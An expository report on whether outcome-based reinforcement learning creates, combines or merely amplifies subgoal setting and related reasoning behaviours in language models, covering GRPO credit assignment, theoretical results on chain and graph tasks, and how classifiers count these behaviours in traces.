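# Emergent Subgoal Setting in Reasoning Models Trained by Reinforcement Learning

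## The question and the terms it needs

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Developers train many of them with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the attempts that ended correctly more likely. In the simplest version, nobody shows the model how to work or grades its working. Yet in its working, the model often names an intermediate target before pursuing it, checks a result, or drops an approach that has failed. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates these habits, assembles them from simpler skills, or brings out something that earlier training data had already put there. Most of the experiments use open models of roughly 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which outsiders can retrain and can sample thousands of times with a manageable amount of compute.

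### One puzzle, worked two ways

Many of these experiments use Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the solver combines a few given whole numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) state in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that the answer uses each number once. In an example from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), the target is 32 and the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4.

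Here are two reasoning traces for it, both invented for illustration. The first works through combinations in turn:

> 25 + 30 = 55. 55 − 3 = 52. 52 − 4 = 48. That is not 32. Try something else. 30 − 25 = 5. 5 × 4 = 20. 20 + 3 = 23. No. Start again. 30 + 3 = 33. 33 − 25 = 8. 8 × 4 = 32.

The second begins from the target:

> 32 is 8 × 4, and I have a 4. So I need to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. 30 − 25 = 5. 5 + 3 = 8. Then 8 × 4 = 32, and I used each number once.

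Both end in a correct answer, and a program that checks only the answer would score them the same.

*Subgoal setting* means proposing an intermediate target before working on it. The line "I need to make 8" in the second trace is an example. The number 8 also appears in the first trace, but only as the result of a subtraction. It is not a subgoal there because it was not stated as a target beforehand.

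*Decomposition*, the broader term, means solving a problem through smaller parts, whether or not the trace names them. Both traces decompose the puzzle, since both build an 8 out of three numbers and then multiply by 4. Park and colleagues draw each Countdown answer as a tree in which every branch is a smaller calculation, so they can read the decomposition off the final expression without the rest of the trace. They also ignore differences that come only from the order of the terms, so the two answers above should count as one pattern. Subgoal setting can't be identified from the final expression, so finding it requires reading the rest of the trace.

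*Backward chaining* means reasoning from the desired result to what it requires, as in "32 is 8 × 4, and I have a 4". It often produces a subgoal, so the two are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the other. For example, a trace may open with "first get something small out of 25 and 30", which is a subgoal that was not derived from 32. Noting that 32 divides by 4, so the last step may be a multiplication, is backward chaining, but it does not yet set a subgoal.

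*Verification* means checking a result against the problem's conditions ("That is not 32", "I used each number once"). *Backtracking* means explicitly abandoning a line of work and trying another ("Start again"). Backtracking usually comes right after a failed check, but a check can also succeed, and a solver can abandon a line that looks hopeless before it produces any result to check.

Gandhi and colleagues studied why one small model improved under reinforcement learning while another barely did, and picked out four behaviours: subgoal setting, backward chaining, verification and backtracking. They describe subgoal setting in general as breaking a complex problem into manageable steps, which covers all decomposition. In the models' output, they look for something narrower, an explicit proposal of an intermediate step to aim at. The narrower definition is more useful here because a model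 can get better at solving problems in parts without ever stating a part in advance.

### The stages of training

A language model learns to solve such puzzles through several kinds of training. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released the data for every stage. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in web pages, scientific PDFs and other documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that this stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

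*Mid-training* continues the same prediction task on a smaller, selected mix of data, which for Olmo was 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The Olmo developers included instruction data and "thinking traces" in that mix to prepare the model for later stages. Further training then taught the model to handle long documents. The result is the *base model*, a language model before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

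The next stage is usually *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, these included examples with long thinking traces. The developers then tuned the model on contrasting pairs of responses before applying reinforcement learning.

This report concerns *outcome-based* reinforcement learning, in which the reward for a whole response depends only on whether its final answer is correct. Much of the literature calls it RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's book on training language models, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs a set of tests instead. Training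 repeatedly samples several answers to each question, adjusts the model towards the correct ones, and returns to the same questions later. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to match a given text, this method rewards any working that leads to the correct answer.

Some training runs reward format as well as correctness. Gandhi and colleagues gave a reward of 1.0 for a correct Countdown answer and a bonus of 0.1 for the right format, while Park and colleagues gave 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for format. Neither scheme rewards subgoals.

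Some developers skip the fine-tuning and apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model. This is called *RL-Zero*, after DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which made the approach famous in early 2025. The "zero" means only that there are no fine-tuning examples. The approach appeals to people who want to know where a behaviour comes from, because a model that checks its work after an RL-Zero run did not learn to do so from fine-tuning examples. It could still have learned this earlier. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, study an Olmo model whose mid-training data contains synthetic reasoning traces, and they point out that seeing a behaviour after reinforcement learning does not establish that the model was unable to produce it before.

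For many open models, nobody outside the company can check what the earlier training contained. Ettinger and colleagues complain that the leading open work on RLVR had built on models whose makers publish the weights but not the pretraining and mid-training data. They mention that if the mid-training data already contained the test questions, rewards unrelated to correctness can raise the score as much as rewards that depend on it.

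### From a correct answer to a change in the model

Many of the studies use an algorithm called GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It scores each response against other responses to the same prompt. The score is the *advantage*:

> advantage of a response = (its reward − the mean reward of the group) ÷ (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

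Suppose the model writes eight responses to the puzzle above and three of them reach 32. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, so their mean is 0.375 and their standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. Each correct response gets a score of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, about −0.77. Some code divides by 7 instead of 8 when computing the standard deviation, which puts the scores slightly closer to zero. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the three correct responses and lowers it for those in the five wrong ones, in proportion to these scores.

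A correct response gets a larger advantage when correct responses are rare. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The case with no successes matters for the question of origins, because this algorithm has no basis for strengthening a behaviour that never appears in a correct response.

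Some results come from PPO, an older method than GRPO. Gandhi and colleagues, who call GRPO a simplified version of PPO, used PPO because it was more stable across their settings, though they add that performance was "anecdotally similar" across algorithms.

### Three answers to "where does it come from?"

One more term: *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct.

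Suppose a base model hardly ever writes anything like "I need to make 8", but writes such things all the time after reinforcement learning. The change could have come about in at least three ways.

The base model may already have the behaviour, and reinforcement learning may only make it more frequent. If so, sampling the base model often enough should produce traces in which it names a sensible subgoal and reaches the answer through it. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, calls this regime *amplification* and identifies it by a large gain in pass@k after training when k, the number of attempts, is small, and little gain when k is large, because the base model also finds the answer if it has enough attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a small, clean example using 29 school-level word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement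 learning, when it always picked its most likely next token, and right afterwards. Given 64 samples per problem, the original model solved all 29.

Reinforcement learning may instead have combined available skills into a procedure the model did not reliably have. When asked directly, the base model can split 32 into 8 × 4 and can make 8 from 25, 30 and 3, but it does not combine these steps when given the whole puzzle. Qu calls such a starting point *composition-limited*. The evidence for composition would be that the base model can do each step in isolation, that complete solutions are absent or extremely rare in its samples, and that they become recoverable after training, so that pass@k rises at large k as well as small. Having the separate skills does not guarantee that training will combine them. *OMEGA* (2025), a study built on mathematics problems, found strong gains on the individual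 skills practised during reinforcement learning but no reliable carry-over to problems that needed two of them together.

The last possibility is that the behaviour had no usable precursor. In that case, the model also fails at the pieces before training, even when a prompt sets them up, yet the behaviour appears afterwards. If the model's data is public, a search of it should also find nothing of the kind. Qu's third regime, *acquisition-limited*, describes a model that starts in this state, but Qu expects it to need more supervised data before reinforcement learning can help, because eight failed attempts all receive zero and give GRPO no learning signal. Qu tested three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on a toy string-editing task. As the argument predicts, versions that had learned only one of the two necessary operations scored zero both before and after reinforcement learning,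 though a toy task cannot show whether the same holds for mathematics. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) still describes it as unclear how far models can learn completely new skills through reinforcement learning.

These observations are difficult to make, because "the base model never does it" can only mean that the model didn't do it in the samples drawn. Qu's version of Gemma-3-1B that knew both operations solved none of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, so there seemed to be no existing composition for training to amplify. But the model then improved under training, and according to the logs it had succeeded at least once on 6 of 2,000 training prompts. Tests of isolated skills can also mislead, because some of Qu's models failed almost every direct test of an operation but carried it out correctly inside some complete solutions.

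Pass@k can also count lucky guesses as successes when a problem has few possible answers. Even when the model doesn't guess, pass@k doesn't measure how it reached the answer. Both of the invented traces above would count as successes, though only one sets a subgoal. So a pass@k result that favours amplification shows that the base model could already solve the problems, but not that it already did so by naming intermediate targets.

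Much of the literature sorts the effects of reinforcement learning into two categories. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, describe the debate as one over whether it teaches new abilities or mainly brings out existing ones. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, uses a rule to make a similar division. A gain counts as new knowledge only if the starting model finishes all eight of its attempts at a problem and gets every one wrong, and otherwise it counts as changed behaviour. The rule is precise, but "new knowledge" would include entirely new skills, new combinations of old skills, and solutions that the starting model finds once in fifty tries.

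The word "emergent" does not distinguish the three histories either, since all of them can look alike on a training curve, with the number of subgoals per response starting low and climbing although nobody asked for subgoals. Gandhi and colleagues describe verification and backtracking as emerging in Qwen-2.5-3B, although their own measurements showed both behaviours before training. In *OMEGA*, "emergent" reasoning means combining known procedures without supervision on the combined task. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), applies the term to abilities that smaller models lacked or that nobody anticipated. Extended from model size to reinforcement learning, that usage suggests a behaviour with no precursor. The word has a longer history in complexity science, where surprise is not enough. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell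 (2025) require new higher-level properties that can be described more simply, with fewer variables. A rising count of subgoals does not establish that such properties exist. On its own, the phrase "emergent subgoal setting" can safely mean only that the behaviour grew during a stage of training that neither demonstrated it nor rewarded it directly.

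## What a reward for final answers can reinforce

A reward that depends only on the final answer can still change how a model reaches that answer, because GRPO applies the same score to every token of a response. If one of the three correct responses in the earlier Countdown example contained the line "I need to make 8", training made that line more likely, along with the arithmetic, the punctuation and any mistakes that didn't affect the final answer. Whether such lines become more common overall depends on how often they appeared in the five incorrect responses.

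### Counting a feature among successes and failures

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) work this out in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* for any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a stated subgoal. They needed the result to interpret experiments with an artificial grammar of rewriting rules, but it applies to any task with a right-or-wrong reward.

Take a group of G responses, n of them correct. The mean reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n))/G. Putting these into the formula for the advantage gives:

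> advantage of a correct response = √((G − n)/n)
>
> advantage of an incorrect response = −√(n/(G − n))

Now suppose that k+ of the correct responses and k− of the incorrect ones have the feature. Adding up their advantages gives the total push on it:

> push = k+ × √((G − n)/n) − k− × √(n/(G − n)) = √(n(G − n)) × (k+/n − k−/(G − n))

The square root in front is positive whenever the group contains both correct and incorrect responses, so the direction of the push depends only on the last bracket. That bracket is the share of correct responses that have the feature minus the share of incorrect responses that have it.

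Suppose G = 8 and n = 3, so three responses are correct and five are incorrect. If two correct responses and one incorrect response state a subgoal, the bracket is 2/3 − 1/5, or +0.47, and stated subgoals become more common. If one correct response and three incorrect ones state a subgoal, the bracket is 1/3 − 3/5, or −0.27, and stated subgoals become less common, even though one of the rewarded responses contained one.

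A feature can also become more common when most of the responses that contain it fail. If two of the three correct responses and three of the five incorrect ones state a subgoal, the bracket is 2/3 − 3/5, or about +0.07. It is positive because responses with a subgoal succeed two times in five, slightly more often than the group's three in eight. If all eight responses state a subgoal, both shares are 1 and the bracket is zero, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages stating one.

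Stated subgoals become more common only where responses that state them succeed more often than other responses to the same prompt. A model may name more subgoals on hard problems, where it also fails more, but GRPO doesn't compare responses across problems, so the difficulty doesn't count against the subgoals. This effect also depends on what the model can already do, since naming 8 as a target doesn't help a model that can't then make 8.

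The formula measures association, so GRPO can't identify which line of a response led to the answer. A model might state a subgoal, not use it, and reach 32 by another route, and the subgoal would still get full credit. Over many prompts, a feature that makes no difference should appear about equally often in responses that score above and below their group's average, so the updates for and against it should roughly cancel. A feature that regularly accompanies something useful would become more common along with it.

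*Rejection fine-tuning*, a simpler method than GRPO, ignores k− because it trains a model to reproduce only its correct responses. Suppose a rare and useless habit happens to appear in one of three correct responses and two of five incorrect ones. Rejection fine-tuning reinforces the habit, while GRPO makes it less likely, since 1/3 − 2/5 is negative. Abdulsalam and colleagues add that the two methods would push in the same direction given unlimited samples and very small updates, so the difference comes from working with small groups.

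Their derivation leaves out several parts of the real algorithm: the clipping that limits how far one update can go, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the weighting of tokens in long and short responses. It also treats each feature separately, although a change to a network's weights affects many phrases at once. They offer it as an argument about the direction of change, and it gives little information about how fast subgoals should grow.

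### Learning to follow a chain

The formula describes one update. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that, in a setting small enough to analyse, many updates can together produce a complete procedure.

Each prompt in their task lists the links of two separate chains of N points, in arbitrary order, and then gives a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the start. It can write other points along the way, and it stops as soon as it writes the end of either chain. The reward is 1 for the right end and 0 for the wrong one, so guessing succeeds half the time.

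If a widely believed conjecture about circuits is true, no fixed-depth transformer with limited numerical precision can always name the right end immediately, so the intermediate points are necessary. But the reward does not single out a sensible way of using them. A model earns nearly full reward whether it steps from each point to the next or wanders back and forth along the right chain for thousands of steps before reaching the end.

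The main theorem concerns a transformer with one attention layer, simplified to be linear. At the start, the model slightly prefers stepping forward to stepping backward, and it has some chance of jumping to the other chain. Training changes only the attention weights and uses the exact average gradient instead of an estimate from samples. If a fixed share of the prompts start within a few steps of the end, the model learns to step forward at every point with probability arbitrarily close to 1, in a training time that grows roughly with N². It then does so from any starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training. The theorem also assumes that no training prompts start at intermediate distances, a condition that Ran-Milo and colleagues think is an artefact of their proof.

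If the short prompts are missing, so that every start is at least a fixed fraction of N from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with N.

The feature-level formula helps explain why. An untrained model sometimes makes a long jump, a move that changes its distance from the end of a chain by two or more. After that, the symmetry of the task makes both ends equally likely. Suppose one move in five is a long jump. The chance of making two moves without one is 64%, but the chance of making thirty without one is about 0.1%. So from a distant start, about half the responses are correct whether or not the first step went forward. Forward steps are about as common in correct responses as in incorrect ones, so the bracket in the formula is close to zero. The model gets plenty of rewarded responses, but the reward is almost unrelated to how it moved. On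 short prompts, a forward step noticeably improves the chance of a correct response.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested the idea on language models, using systems of equations in which some variables depend on others and the prompt asks for the value of one. Problems that need more reasoning steps have higher complexity. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with a reward for the correct answer and the right format. After training only on problems of complexity 15, it scored 52.9% on new problems of that complexity. After training on an even mix of complexities 1 to 15, it scored 96.2%. Training on a mix that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6% on problems of complexity 15. Variety alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, because including simple problems also helped when the number of different complexities and the share of the hardest problems stayed fixed.

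The theorem requires only short prompts in the training set, but in the experiments, training on very simple problems alone did not carry over to the hard ones.

On a version of the task where the relevant variables formed a single chain, the researchers had a language model annotate 100 correct solutions from the trained model. In 98 of them, the trained model used backward chaining, tracing the dependencies back from the requested variable and then computing the values forward. The reward did not specify this strategy. But the count alone doesn't show that training produced it, since Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct may have worked this way before training.

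The theorem has a similar limit, because it assumes a weak preference for going forward and shows how training turns that into reliable travel along a whole chain. It is therefore much better support for the claim that training builds on an existing skill than for the claim that it creates one from nothing. The theorem is also about decomposition rather than stated subgoals, since the points the model writes are results it has already reached. Some of its other simplifications matter less, since the same pattern appeared in further experiments on the chain task when the researchers trained all the weights from random starting values and estimated the gradient from samples.

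### Learning to leave a dead end

Stepping forward is enough on a chain because there are no wrong turns. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, analyse a task in which the model has to back out of wrong turns.

Their graph forks into W branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch has K consecutive stages, and L parallel links cross each stage. The model chooses each move based only on its previous move, including the direction of that move. After pretraining, it is equally likely to choose any available move. Because it has no information about which branch holds the target, its speed depends on how quickly it gets out of the wrong branches.

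The proof compares two ways of training this model further. The first is supervised fine-tuning on shortest paths to the target. These contain no retreats, so the model learns to keep going forward, but its choices when heading back don't change. With L = 5, a model that has just come back across a stage has one link leading out of the branch and five leading back in. It turns around five times out of six, and then keeps going forward to the dead end again. The second is reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to keep going in whichever direction it is heading, so it leaves a wrong branch in one pass.

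Wei and Kim show that the expected search time grows like W × K after reinforcement learning and like W × L^K after fine-tuning on shortest paths, so the gap grows exponentially with the length of a branch. In a simulation with W = 15, K = 15 and L = 5, the model trained by reinforcement learning needed about 900 steps. For those values, L^K is about 30 billion.

The size of the gap depends on the comparison. If an outside program stops the model from making the same move twice, the search time after fine-tuning falls to W × K × L, which is only L times worse. The gap disappears if the fine-tuning examples are successful searches by the model trained with reinforcement learning, with their dead ends and retreats left in. In this setting, a model needs training text that contains retreats. Reinforcement learning provides it through the model's own attempts, but long thinking traces like those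 in Olmo 3's earlier training could also provide it.

Wei and Kim's abstract says that the model learns to backtrack "using only outcome reward", but the reward in their proof is 1 for reaching the target minus a penalty for every step. A response ends only when the model reaches the target, which it always does eventually because the graph is finite. Every response therefore earns the same 1 for correctness, and the whole learning signal comes from the length penalty. Wei and Kim expect a limit on response length to work as well, though they don't prove it. This is plausible, because a model that wanders would run out of steps and get the answer wrong, so responses that backtrack would succeed more often.

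In the proof, training can at first discourage the model from retreating when it is in the middle of a branch. The untrained model turns around at random, so it may head back before reaching the end of the branch, and the target may still lie behind it. Once its forward moves are reliable, heading back almost always means that it has met a dead end, so training encourages retreating. Training can therefore weaken a habit early in a run and strengthen it later, because the habit's value depends on what else the model has learned.

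### What training never samples

The model in this proof could already take every backward step before the extra training began. Moves that don't exist in the graph had a probability of exactly zero, and training could not change that. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) generalize this observation in *The Invisible Leash*. A model trained on its own samples learns only from responses it produces. If the base model gives a correct response zero probability, they argue, that response never appears, so it never earns a reward or becomes more likely. It follows that pass@k after training can't exceed the base model's pass@k once k is large enough.

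Taken literally, the theorem rules out almost nothing. Language models compute the probability of each token with a function called softmax, which never returns exactly zero. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the base model gives every correct solution a positive probability even before reinforcement learning. The statement about pass@k also rules out little, because any positive chance of success brings pass@k close to 1 with enough attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions rarely hold in practice.

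They therefore replace zero with a small threshold, such as a probability of 1 in 10,000, and argue that training is unlikely to lift responses from below it. They support this with a second bound, which depends on how far the model has drifted from the base model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence δ. This bound is correct but too loose to support a firm limit. Even in the strictest case, it lets the probability of a rare response rise to √(2δ), so a drift of 0.01 allows 14%. To keep a response below 0.1%, δ would have to stay under 0.0000005, which means the model has barely changed.

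A practical limit remains, and it depends on the number of samples. If the model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts, about 0.08% of groups of eight responses will contain a success. With 2,000 such problems and eight attempts at each, training should produce one or two successes. At a rate of one in ten million, it would almost certainly produce none. Qu's version of Gemma-3-1B had a handful of successes during training, which puts it near the favourable end of this range. Wu and colleagues calculate that even after 8,192 failures in a row, the true success rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

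Training on easier problems can raise the chance of solving a hard problem much more than drawing extra samples can. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right one time in ten, it solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts, so training on that problem alone would probably achieve nothing. But it succeeds one time in ten on a problem that needs only one of those steps, which gives training many correct answers to reinforce. If practice on short problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model can solve the five-step problem 59% of the time, even though training may never have sampled a solution to it. Training can then reinforce those solutions, because it samples from the updated model rather than the base model.

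This example assumes that the steps are independent and that practice on short problems carries over to long ones. Practice did carry over for Qwen, which scored 91.6% on problems harder than any in its training mix, but *OMEGA* found that separately practised skills did not reliably combine. Wu and colleagues suggest that better coordination of partly reliable skills may explain why training did make new solutions reachable on some tasks.

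Their analysis also implies a limit on how often training can lead a model to state subgoals. In the idealised training they describe, every correct response to a prompt becomes more likely by the same factor. Suppose the base model states a subgoal in 20% of all its responses to a prompt and in 60% of its correct ones. Training then moves the overall rate towards 60% but not above it. A higher rate would require something the idealisation leaves out, such as habits carried over from other prompts.

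A base model should produce phrases like "first I need to make" now and then on almost any problem, because they are ordinary English, so the wording of a subgoal is unlikely to be the obstacle. The model may much more rarely name a helpful target, reach it, and go on to the right answer, and only that whole sequence earns the reward.

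## How subgoal setting is detected in reasoning traces

To show that training made subgoals more common, researchers have to count them before and after training, but there is far too much text for people to read. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, split traces into short steps and found that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote about 456 steps per problem on a set of competition mathematics questions. Researchers therefore usually have a second language model, the *classifier*, label or count the behaviours in each trace. The totals depend on the classifier's instructions, which differ between research groups.

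### Three sets of instructions

Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, count the distinct occurrences of four behaviours in each trace, using one question per behaviour. They measured each behaviour by its average count per response. One of their examples of verification is a remark that a sequence gives 1 when the target is 22, so a model that tries ten combinations in Countdown and notes each time that the result is wrong would score about ten verifications.

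In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a training method called Critique-GRPO, but first examine what models do after ordinary GRPO. They use GPT-4o to look for six behaviours, the four from Gandhi and colleagues plus summarization (taking stock of what is done and what remains) and anticipation (foreseeing errors or considering alternatives). They prompt GPT-4o to count each behaviour but record only whether it occurs in a response, so a response with five subgoals scores the same as a response with one.

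In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) compared a 15-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition. They first used GPT-5.4 to split each trace into steps that, joined together, reproduce the original exactly. In a second pass, GPT-5.4 gave each step exactly one of eight labels. Four of these are the behaviours from Gandhi and colleagues, and the others are problem setup, forward reasoning (ordinary calculation and deduction), final answer, and steps that only repeat something already established. They then measured the share of steps with each label.

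The three groups also define subgoal setting differently. Zhang and colleagues define it as breaking a problem into smaller steps. Their example is "Step 1... Step 2...", which a model can write without stating a target. Their GPT-4o prompt uses a different example, a sentence about what the model will try first and what it will do then, so the classifier may have been stricter than the definition. Pardinas and colleagues require the model to state a target in the trace before working on it, and they tell the classifier to count merely computing an intermediate result as forward reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues also look for an explicit proposal, such as "To solve this, we first need to...".

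Neighbouring categories also overlap. Gandhi and colleagues' example of backward chaining begins "To reach the target of 75, we need", which differs by only a few words from their example of a subgoal. Zhang and colleagues illustrate summarization with a sentence that ends "next, we need to...", which Pardinas and colleagues might well count as a subgoal.

### One trace under each rule

Here is another invented trace for the puzzle with the target 32 and the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4. Each line is one step:

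> Step 1: 32 is 8 × 4, so I need to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3.
>
> Step 2: First, let's get something small out of 25 and 30.
>
> 30 − 25 = 5.
>
> 5 + 3 = 8.
>
> Step 3: 8 × 4 = 32.
>
> That matches the target, and I used each number once.
>
> So the answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Gandhi and colleagues would count two subgoals, the 8 and the "something small". Because they ask about each behaviour separately, the first line can also count as backward chaining. Pardinas and colleagues allow each step only one label, so they would have to choose between the two for that line. "Backward chaining" fits better because the line starts from the target and works out what it requires. That leaves one subgoal in seven steps. Zhang and colleagues would record that subgoal setting is present.

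Now suppose the trace contains only "Step 1: 30 − 25 = 5. Step 2: 5 + 3 = 8. Step 3: 8 × 4 = 32." It has no stated target, but it still fits Zhang and colleagues' definition.

| Rule | Subgoals in the full trace | Subgoals in the version with numbered sums only |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues: count occurrences | 2 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues: present or absent, by their written definition | 1 | 1 |
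| Pardinas and colleagues: one label per step | 1 of 7 steps (14%) | 0 of 3 steps |

The totals in the last row also depend on how the classifier divides the text into steps, because the prompt from Pardinas and colleagues doesn't specify how large a step should be. If the classifier counted the three calculations in the full trace as one step, the share would be one in five, or 20%, for the same text.

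Published figures are much lower than in this small example. Pardinas and colleagues found that subgoal setting made up 0.5% of steps before reinforcement learning and 1.4% after. At rates this low, small classification errors matter a great deal. If the classifier mislabelled one ordinary step in a hundred as subgoal setting, it would add almost a full percentage point, about twice the starting figure. A constant error rate would largely cancel out when comparing the two figures, but the rate may have changed because training also changed how the model writes. The trained model used about 35% fewer tokens per step in correct responses. Neither Pardinas and colleagues nor Gandhi and colleagues report how often human readers agreed with their classifier.

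One label's share can also rise because another's falls. In the same comparison, steps that only repeat earlier results dropped from 21.4% to 14.2%. If the remaining steps had kept their proportions, every other label's share would have risen by about 9%. That would have moved subgoal setting from 0.5% to 0.55%, which is very little of the increase. Despite its name, the starting model, Apriel-Base, had already been trained on example reasoning traces, so the figures don't show how often a true base model states subgoals.

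### Recording how the steps connect

ReasoningFlow (Lee et al., June 2026) turns a trace into a graph that records whether the model pursued its subgoals, which a count of subgoals leaves out. Each node is a sentence or part of a sentence and has one of eight labels, such as Reasoning, Planning or Reflection. Each edge runs from an earlier node to a later one and has one of fourteen labels. An *execute* edge joins a plan to the step that carries it out, a *decompose* edge joins a broad plan to a more detailed one, and a *backtrack* edge joins a plan to the alternative that replaces it.

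In the full trace above, "I need to make 8" would be a Planning node. A decompose edge would lead from it to "get something small out of 25 and 30", and an execute edge would lead from there to 30 − 25 = 5. The graph would show that the second subgoal is part of the first and that the model acted on it. A plan that the model dropped would have no execute edge.

The Planning label is broader than subgoal setting because it covers any statement of what to do next. For example, "I should double-check" is a Planning node in this scheme, even though it starts a verification. To count subgoals, a researcher would have to separate the plans that name an intermediate target from the rest.

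Lee and colleagues checked human agreement more carefully than most. Four of them annotated 31 traces by hand, with two people independently labelling each trace. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.89 for node labels and 0.92 for edges. These values are high, but both annotators started from the same division into steps, so the figures don't measure disagreement about where a step begins. The most common disagreement over nodes was whether to label something as Reasoning or another type. For example, one annotator labelled a sentence about using the midpoint formula to find a point's coordinates as Reasoning and the other as Planning, which is the same distinction as between doing an intermediate calculation and announcing one.

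The researchers used Google's Gemini models to annotate 1,260 further traces from five models on mathematics, science and debating questions. They compared the Gemini annotations with the human ones using the F1 score, which combines how many of the right labels a method finds with how many of its labels are right, and has a maximum of 1. The best Gemini models scored 0.865 for nodes but only 0.646 for edges. When the researchers instead corrected 30 of the automatic annotations, the original labels scored 0.909 for nodes and 0.869 for edges against the corrected versions. This second check is more lenient because people who start from a finished annotation may leave doubtful labels as they are. Conclusions based on edges, including whether a model carried out a plan, are therefore less secure than conclusions based on nodes.

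The graphs show behaviour that coarser schemes miss. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning models check and correct intermediate work about 19 times per trace and check a finished answer 6 times. They also compared how often each pattern of two connected nodes occurs in different models. Two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, differed by 0.083 on a scale where 0 means identical. The reasoning models built from the same two families, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, differed by 0.010. Something in how reasoning models are made makes their traces more similar in structure, but this comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of their other training.

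Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, start from psychology instead. Their taxonomy of 28 elements of reasoning lists managing goals and decomposing a problem separately.

All of these schemes fix the categories in advance, so they can find only what their authors thought to look for. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) instead has a language model propose ways that traces differ, then clusters the proposals into categories. Other researchers track strategic grams, which are recurring phrases that steer a solution. Categories that come from the data may catch unexpected habits, but they may not include one for subgoal setting. Another set of traces may also produce different categories, which makes it hard to compare studies.

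### Whether a stated subgoal affects the answer

A classifier can detect a subgoal that had no effect on the result. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much each behaviour contributes to success. They took problems that the original model had failed, such as 87 from a mathematics set for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and collected the model's correct responses after reinforcement learning. They defined a behaviour's "contribution" as the share of these responses that contain it. Subgoal setting and summarization scored highest, and they concluded that planning is the main contributor to success.

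The measure doesn't support that conclusion, because it leaves out incorrect responses. If incorrect responses set subgoals just as often, a high contribution isn't evidence that the subgoals helped. This is a practical concern because the definition is broad and some models number their steps almost by default.

In an example from their appendix, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning tries to find an angle in a cone with a sphere inside it. The model first writes that it will break the problem down, then uses seven numbered headings. Some headings name real targets, such as finding the angle, but "Geometry Understanding" does not. An early mistake about similar triangles leads to a cosine of 0 instead of the correct 7/25. The last heading is for verification, but under it the model calculates a length it never uses and then repeats its previous calculation. A classifier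 could reasonably label this response as containing both subgoal setting and verification, even though its answer is wrong.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, test influence more directly, by changing the trace. They stop it just before a chosen sentence and let the model continue from there many times. In some continuations the model writes the original sentence or an equivalent, and in others it writes a sentence with a different meaning. If the final answers differ between the two groups, the sentence influenced the answer. They used 100 continuations for these comparisons and mainly studied a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. The sentences with unusually large effects were typically those in which the model planned or backtracked.

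If the model reaches 32 in 90% of continuations that include "I need to make 8" and in 60% of those with a different sentence in its place, stating the target makes a considerable difference. If both figures are 90%, the sentence may have had no effect. But the model may also have set 8 as its target earlier, or it may be able to arrive at that target a few lines later. A small difference between the figures therefore shows that the model did not need the sentence at that point, but not that it did not use it.

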